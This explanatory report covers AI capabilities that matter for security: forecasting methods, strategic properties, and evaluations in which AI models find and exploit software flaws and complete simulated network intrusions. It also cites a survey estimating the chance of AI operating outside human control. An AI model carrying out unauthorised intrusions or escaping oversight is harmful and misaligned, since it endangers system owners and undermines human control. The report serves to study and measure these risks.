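# AI capabilities that matter for governance and security: how likely they are and what speeds or slows them

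## Why some AI capabilities matter for governance and security

Some abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems could change how states defend themselves, watch their citizens, spy on one another and keep agreements. Examples include finding weaknesses in other people's software, tracking vehicles in satellite images, and detecting lies, if a machine could ever do that reliably. Researchers in AI governance, the study of the institutions and rules under which people build and use AI, want to know how strong these abilities will become, in what order they will arrive, and whether anyone can speed up some and slow down others.

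In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Allan Dafoe (2018) describes a scenario in which a leading laboratory comes to believe that with a big push it could, within 6 to 24 months, develop techniques that outperform people in strategically important fields. His examples were lie detection, the mapping and manipulation of social networks, cyber-operations, signals and imagery intelligence (information from intercepted communications and from satellite, aerial or drone pictures), strategy, bargaining or persuasion, engineering, science, and perhaps AI research itself. The people in the scenario know that breakthroughs are likely, but not which ability will come first, how it will work, or whether several small advances might combine into something much larger.

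Dafoe presented the scenario as a hypothetical and did not predict that any laboratory would soon face it. He cited a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave roughly a 10% chance that AI would beat all humans at all tasks within ten years. He warned that nobody knew whether these researchers were good at assigning probabilities.

The order in which AI capabilities arrive matters because their effects differ so much. Dafoe asks, for instance, how likely the world is to get AI that gives wise advice before it gets AI that can win a war with a single cyber-attack. In an appendix on what to forecast, he names potent cyber-offence, surveillance and imagery intelligence, and lie detection as security capabilities worth tracking. He also asks which capabilities could help institutions keep the world stable while infringing least on people's freedom, how likely those capabilities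 are, and what anyone could do to make them more likely.

### Capability, deployment and dual use

A capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The definition includes the conditions because performance can vary with them. A program that matches faces well in passport photographs may do badly with images from a street camera in dim light and rain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence whose advisers include nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines the term in nearly the same way and adds how competently the system performs the task.

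Deployment is an organisation's use of a capability, given its data, staff and budget and the laws it must follow. It can come years after the capability is developed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system may perform superbly inside the company that built it and still stay out of wide use for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons.

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes a contract dispute between the department and Anthropic, the company that Amodei heads and that makes the Claude models. Amodei notes that the American government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble these records into a picture of any person's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Anthropic's contracts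 with the department had never included mass domestic surveillance, and the department wanted terms that allowed "any lawful use". Amodei was arguing his company's side, but by his account the data and the technique were both available, so the dispute was about how AI would be used.

An ability is dual-use when it can serve both protective and harmful ends. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI is dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is. They doubted that researchers could simply avoid producing work that someone might use for harm, and they gave two examples of dual use. A system that examines software for flaws helps both the owner who wants to repair them and the intruder who wants to exploit them, and a drone that delivers parcels need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. According to Dafoe, outsiders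 may also find it hard to tell the training of a dangerous military system from the training of a harmless commercial one. This would make it hard to check compliance with a treaty.

The 2018 report on malicious use grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors included Dafoe and Amodei, who was then at OpenAI. They considered only deliberate harm from technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. They divided the threats into digital, physical and political. Unless defences improved, they expected AI to widen existing threats, add new ones and change what a typical attack looks like.

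Brundage and colleagues' reasoning about attackers' costs has held up better than any of their individual scenarios. An attacker usually has to choose between scale and quality. A fraudulent email written for one victim works better than a generic one, but it requires research into that victim's friends, colleagues and habits. If software does the research, the attacker can send tailored messages to thousands of people, including people whose language the attacker does not speak. Automation also makes surveillance easier to expand. Once a face-recognition system works, running it on many more cameras costs far less than hiring analysts to watch the footage. Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out dangers that arise between competitors who mean no harm, such as a race in which each side cuts corners on safety. Those dangers are central to Dafoe's agenda.

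### Strategic properties

Dafoe proposes sorting capabilities by their strategic properties, meaning how a new ability changes what states and the people in them can do to one another.

The most familiar of these is the balance between attack and defence. Dafoe calls a technology defence-biased when, for a given goal, attacking costs relatively more than defending, and he expects such technology to make a world of several powers more stable. Automated search for software flaws is hard to classify this way because it can help both defenders of well-kept networks and attackers of neglected ones. In a fictional scenario by Brundage and colleagues, big companies and some governments adopt the technique first and their systems become safer. A year or two later, criminal groups use it to attack older phones, laptops and household devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay a ransom. *The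 Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) distinguishes several further meanings of the balance, including the extent of damage and the scope for coercion, and concludes that it is more useful to ask how AI will shift the balance than whom it favours.

A destruction-biased technology makes it relatively easy to destroy value, though perhaps hard to capture any. For example, an intruder who burns out the transformers in a rival's power grid gains no electricity. Such a weapon is much more useful to someone who wants revenge than to a state that wants to conquer and govern territory.

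Some abilities give an advantage to whoever strikes first or develops them first. For example, nuclear powers deter attack by keeping a second-strike force, meaning weapons that can survive a first attack and retaliate, such as missiles on trucks that keep moving. If one state could use imagery intelligence to locate all of a rival's trucks at once, it would have a reason to strike before the rival learned to hide them again. The rival, knowing this, would have a reason to fire before losing them. In slides for a talk, Dafoe listed AI-driven intelligence, cyber-operations and drones as developments that could leave nuclear forces vulnerable.

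An extreme first-mover advantage would be a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described as enough to "achieve complete world domination". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects examples suggested by other writers, including defences that would undermine mutual assured destruction and cyber-attacks that would completely disable an enemy's means of retaliation. Nobody has shown that such systems are feasible, but the belief that a rival is close to such a lead can still do damage, because it gives a government reason to hurry. Dafoe worries that the mere perception of military potential could start a heavily funded race in which developers neglect safety.

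Capabilities also differ in how far they concentrate power. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats the most advanced AI as a chokepoint because the world depends on a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure behind them, so the state that controls them can coerce others. AI can also concentrate power within a country. Dictators have historically needed willing soldiers to put down protests, and autonomous weapons would remove that check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that automated armies could make coups more likely.

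Dafoe lists whether a capability favours autocracy or democracy separately from whether it concentrates power. Concentrated power and autocracy often go together, but a democracy could also be the state that holds the chokepoint. Cheap surveillance of a whole population favours autocracy because it lets a government find and disrupt an opposition group while it is still small. Software that helps scattered citizens act together favours democracy. As an example, Dafoe imagines an American voter who promises to back a third-party candidate if 40% of the remaining electorate does the same.

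The agenda presents all of this as open questions, with no scale for measuring the answers. Dafoe also allows that developers may have some choice, and could build certain kinds of AI to be more transparent or more stabilising than they would otherwise be. The properties seem best read as describing a capability together with its likely users and its design, since a change in either may change the label. For example, a state planning a first strike wants to find all the missile trucks, and so does an inspector who has to count them under an arms-control treaty.

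### The same ability in different hands

Lie detection is the clearest example of a single capability that could have opposite political effects. The example depends on a hypothetical method that is far more reliable than any existing one and works even on unwilling and well-prepared subjects.

Arms-control inspectors usually look for physical things such as missiles, factories and test sites. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) proposed looking for violations "in people, not in places", partly as a supplement to physical inspection. A state can hide a laboratory underground, but some people must know it is there. Inspectors who could question officials and engineers at various levels, and trust their answers, would have less territory to search. They could also check promises whose violation leaves little visible evidence. With a lie detector that both sides trusted, each government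 could show a suspicious treaty partner that it was keeping its word.

A ruler could use reliable lie detection to uncover plots against him. A plot survives only while every plotter can keep quiet. If the ruler could test each general and minister once a month by asking whether they had discussed his removal, most plots would end with the first recruit. Dafoe lists advanced lie detection first among the technologies he thinks could make totalitarian rule robust, ahead of social manipulation and autonomous weapons. He also suggests that if the public trusted tests of sincerity in video and audio, politicians might become more sincere or better at deceiving themselves.

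The same detector, with the same accuracy, could have different effects depending on who may ask the questions, who may refuse to answer, and what happens to a person who fails. Whether the world should want such a detector sooner therefore depends a great deal on the institutions in place when it arrives.

A capability's effects also depend on how it is designed. Dafoe points to cryptographic methods that would let an investigator search surveillance data for evidence of a crime without being able to read the rest. These methods might ease the tradeoff between security and privacy, but they would not stop a government that preferred to read everything.

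### From narrow systems to general models

In 2018 it was natural to discuss these abilities as if each would come in a separate system, because the AI systems that Dafoe was writing about were narrow. A narrow AI system performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks. Programs at the time were far above human level at some games and far below it at others, and some software recognised faces well while other programs struggled with simple common-sense questions. If progress stayed that uneven, Dafoe expected some transformative abilities to come long before others. He noted that many thinkers found the opposite plausible. They suspected that a core faculty of general reasoning, even at the level of a four-year-old child, would let AI systems learn new fields quickly and so bring many abilities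 close together.

By 2026 neither picture fits very well. General models now have several of the abilities on Dafoe's list. Amodei says American national security agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. The skills overlap in ordinary use too. Bengio and colleagues observe that systems that write working software also help people create malicious software. But they also found that at the end of 2025 leading models still excelled at hard tasks while failing at some easier ones. A model's ability to plan an operation therefore doesn't imply that it can tell which of the planners is lying.

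Because AI capabilities develop unevenly, dangerous ones may appear before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at all or nearly all mental tasks. This could happen under any definition of AGI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written safety frameworks on that assumption, with extra precautions that begin when a model reaches a specific dangerous capability.

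General models also complicate restrictions on specific abilities. A government could ban a stand-alone hacking tool without affecting translation software. When one model can do both, restricting the model also restricts its use for translation, and people disagree about how well developers can block one ability without affecting the other.

Legislators have been slow to respond to this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 58% of the legal and policy instruments it examined impose provisions on general-purpose AI without defining it. Most of the definitions that do exist describe what a model produces. Of these definitions, 27 are of "generative AI" and only eight are of "general-purpose AI". A definition based on output covers both a cartoon generator and a model that can break into a bank's network, and gives regulators no way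 to distinguish them.

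## What it means for a capability to arrive, and how to estimate when

Forecasters and regulators both need definitions precise enough to separate a cartoon generator from a hacking tool. Nobody can say when AI will "do intelligence analysis" without first deciding what would count as doing it. An arrival threshold specifies what task a system must do, how accurately, under what conditions and at what cost, for the capability to count as having arrived. It often needs to name the user too, because an agency with its own engineers can get good work out of a system that a small police force could not operate.

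### One ability, two answers

In 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that month, reported that the company had reached the goal. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition gives no cost or success rate, so a system that finished a few such tasks and failed at most of them would qualify.

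In November OpenAI published success rates for the work its researchers give to agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step jobs on their own. Agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

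If the threshold is that agents complete 80% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers delegate, the research intern had not arrived as of November, although by OpenAI's own test it had arrived in September.

The right threshold depends on the use. An analyst who checks every lead can benefit from a machine that is right half the time. A government that hoped to destroy all of a rival's mobile missiles in one strike would have to find nearly all of them, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city.

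*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) sets unusually careful thresholds for hacking. It is a supplement to AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI research becomes automated and leads to superintelligence during 2027. An AI has a "hacking horizon" of T if it can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a team of five top professionals time T to complete. To count as a replacement for such a team, the AI must complete 95% of the tasks, more cheaply or faster than the team would. For a standard set of 40 practice problems, Dean also specifies ten attempts and a cost no higher than a human's.

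### Extending a measured trend

Once a threshold is expressed as a number, a forecaster can look for a trend that leads to it. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

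When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon of a public model was 27 hours, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

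From these two figures anyone can estimate when the horizon will reach 160 hours, or four working weeks:

doublings needed = log₂(160 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.6

time needed = 2.6 × 3.6 months ≈ 9 months

Counting from November 2026, that points to August 2027. But the doubling time depends on the period chosen. METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives a different value for each of three starting years.

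| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time from 27 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR in January 2026, models since 2024 | 7.5 months |
| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026 | 9 months |
| 131 days | METR in January 2026, models since 2023 | 11 months |
| 196 days | METR in January 2026, models since 2019 | 17 months |

The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models were largely the same.

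The starting horizon is less certain than the doubling time. In the January set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large in the 27-hour figure would move the 160-hour date a little over four months earlier or later.

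Requiring higher reliability makes the estimated date later. In METR's 2025 data, horizons at 80% success were roughly five times shorter than at 50%. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of only about five and a half hours at 80%. It would need 4.9 doublings to reach 160 hours at 80% success, which would take nearly 18 months.

Extending the line also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold steps. Above half an hour, the relation between task length and difficulty was close to a straight line.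 This gives mild support for extending the line from 27 hours, but there are few very long tasks to test it on.

Growth could also slow down. An early 2026 post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The post put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and METR's figures showed no slowdown by November.

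*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates how hard these trends are to use, even for specialists. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up. Within two months a new model's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original forecast, but the comparison is loose because the tasks had changed in the meantime.

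### Why software may be a poor guide to intelligence work

A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, so developers can let a model attempt such tasks millions of times and reward the successes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, with the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

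Kinniment and colleagues tested models on some work of that other kind. They asked models to design new tests of AI that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged none of the results good enough. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models have made progress on test design. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. But there are still too few such tasks to show a trend that anyone could extend.

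Much intelligence work looks more like these tasks than like programming. An analyst may have to decide whether trucks leaving a base are on exercise or preparing for war. The other side may be trying to mislead her, and the true answer may stay secret for decades, so nobody can turn that decision into a million practice problems with an answer key. METR's trend is probably a better guide to parts of the job that are easier to check, such as translating an intercepted message or breaking into a test network.

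Even within software, AI performs much worse on real work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the two using data from inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports Naam's 80%-success time horizons for real work as 16 minutes (adjusted) at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The horizons Naam extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

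The comparison has two weaknesses. Naam derived the longer horizons from a general index of AI capability, not from direct measurements by METR. Employees may also delegate jobs that are badly explained or impossible, whereas METR chooses self-contained tasks. But an intelligence agency would face badly explained jobs too, so the office figures seem more accurate for forecasting what AI will do there.

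### Asking experts

A survey can cover abilities for which no test exists. It shows what informed people believe, which matters in itself if those people write a government's plans, but their beliefs may be wrong. When Dafoe cited his survey of AI researchers in 2018, he added that the respondents were not experts at forecasting or at the large-scale development of their own field.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent survey. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran it with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people answered more than 70 questions each. The respondents included current and former officials, military officers and academic or technical specialists; 87% had worked for the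 American government or still did, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience.

Among respondents, 63% expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032 and 80% expected them by 2035, with superintelligent systems roughly five years later. They agreed much less about the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

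The survey probably underrepresents officials who think AI is unimportant, because the institute sought out people with relevant experience and more than 93% of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. Most of the answers also come from one country's government. Even a random sample of 111 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the 63% figure.

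Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that the respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the respondents work on AI policy and probably read those forecasts. The timelines are also for AI in general, so someone who expects AGI-like systems in 2032 has not estimated when a machine will be able to follow a vehicle across a city, or how many errors it will make.

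Expert opinion can also move quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. Roughly, AI reaches this level when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. By 10 November Kokotajlo and his colleagues all thought AI was likely to reach it during 2027, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The main reason was a new estimate from METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

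### Forecasts that someone can score

A forecasting question specifies a date and a rule for deciding the answer, so anyone can later compare the forecast with what happened. The Brier score is a common measure for this. It equals (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Todd (2026) gives an example from his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by December 2027. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the solution holds up, his score on that question is (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86. Events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14, so it takes a long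 series of questions, rather than one bad score, to show whether a forecaster's probabilities can be trusted.

Few security forecasts have been precise enough for this treatment. *COVID-19 Surveillance Strengthens Authoritarian Governments* (Clark, 2020) described a possible 2025 for Foretell, a crowd-forecasting project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In the scenario, the pandemic speeds up the development of surveillance technology. Public resistance slows it in democracies, while China and other authoritarian states gain a data advantage and export cheap systems to developing countries.

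Clark broke the scenario into measures that forecasters could predict over the following year, such as the number of papers on computer vision, the money raised by surveillance companies and American media interest in privacy. This was a sensible way to make a vague picture testable, but it left large gaps. The measures of Chinese exports and of face recognition in American cities were still pending, and Clark was asking readers to suggest how to measure government use of face recognition in China. The measures that were ready were also weak evidence, since papers on computer vision, for example, could multiply because of driverless cars.

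Clark gave no probability for the scenario and no rule for deciding whether it had come true, and the post records no outcomes, so the scenario can't fairly be scored as a hit or a miss. In 2025, one person could say that surveillance had spread much as Clark described, another could deny that it was "the greatest threat to democracy", and they would have no agreed test to settle the argument.

Dean's security forecast is much more exact. Dean expected leading American AI companies to tighten security around their models during 2026, up to a level that would withstand a criminal syndicate with a budget of up to $1 million. Dean still expected China to steal the most advanced American model in early 2027, and expected protection against the most capable states to come about a year after the first improvement. The theft is the most important event in the forecast, but in December 2026 it is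 too soon to score. The security levels are hard to score from outside because only a competent attack shows how well a company can resist one.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the people behind AI 2027, compares the actual speed of progress with the speed the wider scenario predicted. In February, it found that measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace when averaged over categories of prediction, or 75% when averaged over individual predictions. A preliminary update in July raised the 65% figure to about 75%. Although progress on most measures was slower than predicted, Lifland and colleagues concluded in November that AI was already speeding up AI research, the measure the scenario's makers care about most, by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

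Todd's review covers more forecasters. In October 2026, he looked back over the previous 18 months and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems.

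Some of the misses were large. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

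A different selection of forecasts suggests nearly the opposite. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had settled five prominent predictions by August 2026 and counted four as misses, including the predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for their fame are a poor sample. But some of the misses concern deployment, and Todd agrees that most forecasters were right to expect little effect so far on employment or economic growth. People seem to have underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests, while some of the best-known forecasters overestimated how quickly organisations would change as a result.

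This is a reason to forecast earlier arrival dates for checkable skills. It is a much weaker reason to do so for lie detection or judging an enemy's intentions, because hardly any of Todd's evidence concerns such abilities.

### Multiplying the conditions

Where there is no trend to extend and no record of settled questions, a forecaster can list the conditions that an ability needs and estimate each. If ability A requires conditions C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on by a certain date, then

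P(A) = P(C₁) × P(C₂ given C₁) × P(C₃ given C₁ and C₂) × …

A system that warns of military attacks more reliably than human analysts might need a model that reasons well about mixed evidence, enough past cases with known answers to test it on, resistance to false signs planted by an adversary, and a tolerable cost. If, for illustration, each has a 70% chance of being in place by 2032, multiplying the four numbers gives 24%.

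That calculation is correct only if the conditions are independent, and they rarely are. A breakthrough in general reasoning would help with both the evidence and the planted signs, and a surge of military funding would help with almost everything. If each later condition has a 90% chance once the earlier ones hold, the combined probability rises to 0.7 × 0.9³, or 51%. Meeting one condition can also make another less likely. For example, a detector that works well and becomes famous gives adversaries a reason to study how to fool it. If we know only that each of the four conditions has a 70% chance, the combined probability could be anywhere from zero to 70%.

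The length of the list also affects the result. A sceptic who divides the same ability into ten conditions at 90% each gets 35% overall, and every further condition lowers the figure unless the forecaster raises the other probabilities to match. A list that describes only one route to an ability also leaves out the chance that engineers will find another.

The method is more useful for finding the least likely condition than for producing a final number. If a forecaster assigns a 95% probability to the necessary reasoning model and 20% to resistance to deception, news of a better model hardly changes the overall probability. A convincing demonstration that the system withstands deception could raise it fourfold.

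## Cyber-offence: what AI systems can already do

Cyber-offence means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems to enter, spy on or damage them. A model's skill at this is far easier to measure than its skill at judging an enemy's intentions, because a tester can usually check automatically whether the model got into a machine. The evidence is therefore unusually good, and some of it dates from December 2026.

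Reports about "AI hackers" may refer to any of three abilities. The first is finding a flaw, which is a mistake in a program or its setup that an intruder could use. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day while the people who could repair it do not know about it. The second is exploitation, which means turning a flaw into working access. This is often harder than finding the flaw, because many flaws only make a program crash, and phones and browsers have several layers of protection. The third is carrying out a whole intrusion, from a first look at a network to a final goal such as copying a company's research files, which can take dozens of steps across many machines.

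An AI system can be good at finding flaws but poor at carrying out intrusions. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, introduces a test of whole operations. It reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes.

These abilities also threaten different victims. A bank that installs every update is most at risk from a model that discovers and exploits new flaws. A hospital with ten-year-old computers could lose its records to a model that has never found a new flaw, provided the model can complete an intrusion using flaws that have been public for years.

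### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to roughly 50 companies, citing safety. Logan Graham of Anthropic said that within a few weeks these partners had found many thousands of flaws they estimated to be of high or critical severity, sometimes twice as many as they would normally find in a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports this and an independent test by the security firm XBOW, in which Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code.

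XBOW also found limits to the model's abilities. Many flaws arise only from a program's settings or from a bad interaction between two sound components, and the model did worse without a running copy of the target than without the source code. It was only fair or mediocre at some tasks that required judgement about risk. Giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

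AI-assisted discovery of software flaws already affects ordinary computer users. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 governments and companies were working on urgent updates after AI helped find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of the world's websites depend on.

Exploitation has also improved quickly. An Epoch AI index combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored two to three months ahead.

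Later models soon reached the maximum score on some of these tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to build exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model's training data had included material about those flaws, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 39.0% on that version and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test. The lower figures are probably better estimates of what the model can do with flaws it has not seen. Even so, during the second test the model found and used two zero-days that OpenAI had not known about.

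In September 2026 Irregular published a broader set of results for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, and the testers plant no flaws and prepare no route to a solution. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
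|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (whole operations) | 27% | 59% |
| Single tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Irregular's difficulty labels are predictions, and they match the results poorly below the Elite level. GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, so human experts seem to be bad at predicting how difficult a challenge will be for a model.

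GPT-6 Astra's zero-days included flaws in a widely used database, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. However, Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer, so the flaw would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's browser.

The newer model was better at nearly everything an intruder does except evading detection, and its flat score there may matter more than any of the increases.

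### The cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attack or defence. The best-known ranges for AI belong to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release. AISI gives a model a goal and access to the network, and the model works without human help.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two simulated attacks. *The Last Ones* is a 32-step attack on a small company's network, from a first survey to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Cooling Tower* is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a factory or power plant.

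No model had completed either range before Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it completed *The Last Ones* in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It failed on *Cooling Tower*, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that it got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed *Cooling Tower* in three of ten attempts and *The Last Ones* in six.

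OpenAI caught up within about a month of the Mythos announcement, although Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) says AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed *The Last Ones* in two of ten runs. AISI's later figure is three of ten.

With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval), so it cannot be reliably ranked above a model that succeeds twice. The change from no successes in any earlier model to several successes among the newest ones is more informative.

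Success also depends on how much computing power the tester allows. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power used during the attempt, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount of progress. AISI's researchers saw no plateau. They stopped the runs at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and think that recent models would have gone further with more.

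Both ranges were easy targets in important respects: they had no defenders, little defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called *Zero Energy*. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI did not deliberately leave a weak route for models to find, as it had in the earlier ranges.

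On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved the range the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and a technical fault unrelated to the model ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

| Range | Model | Complete successes |
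|---|---|---|
| *The Last Ones* | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| *The Last Ones* | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| *The Last Ones* | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| *Cooling Tower* | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| *Zero Energy* | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| *Zero Energy* | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| *Zero Energy* | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

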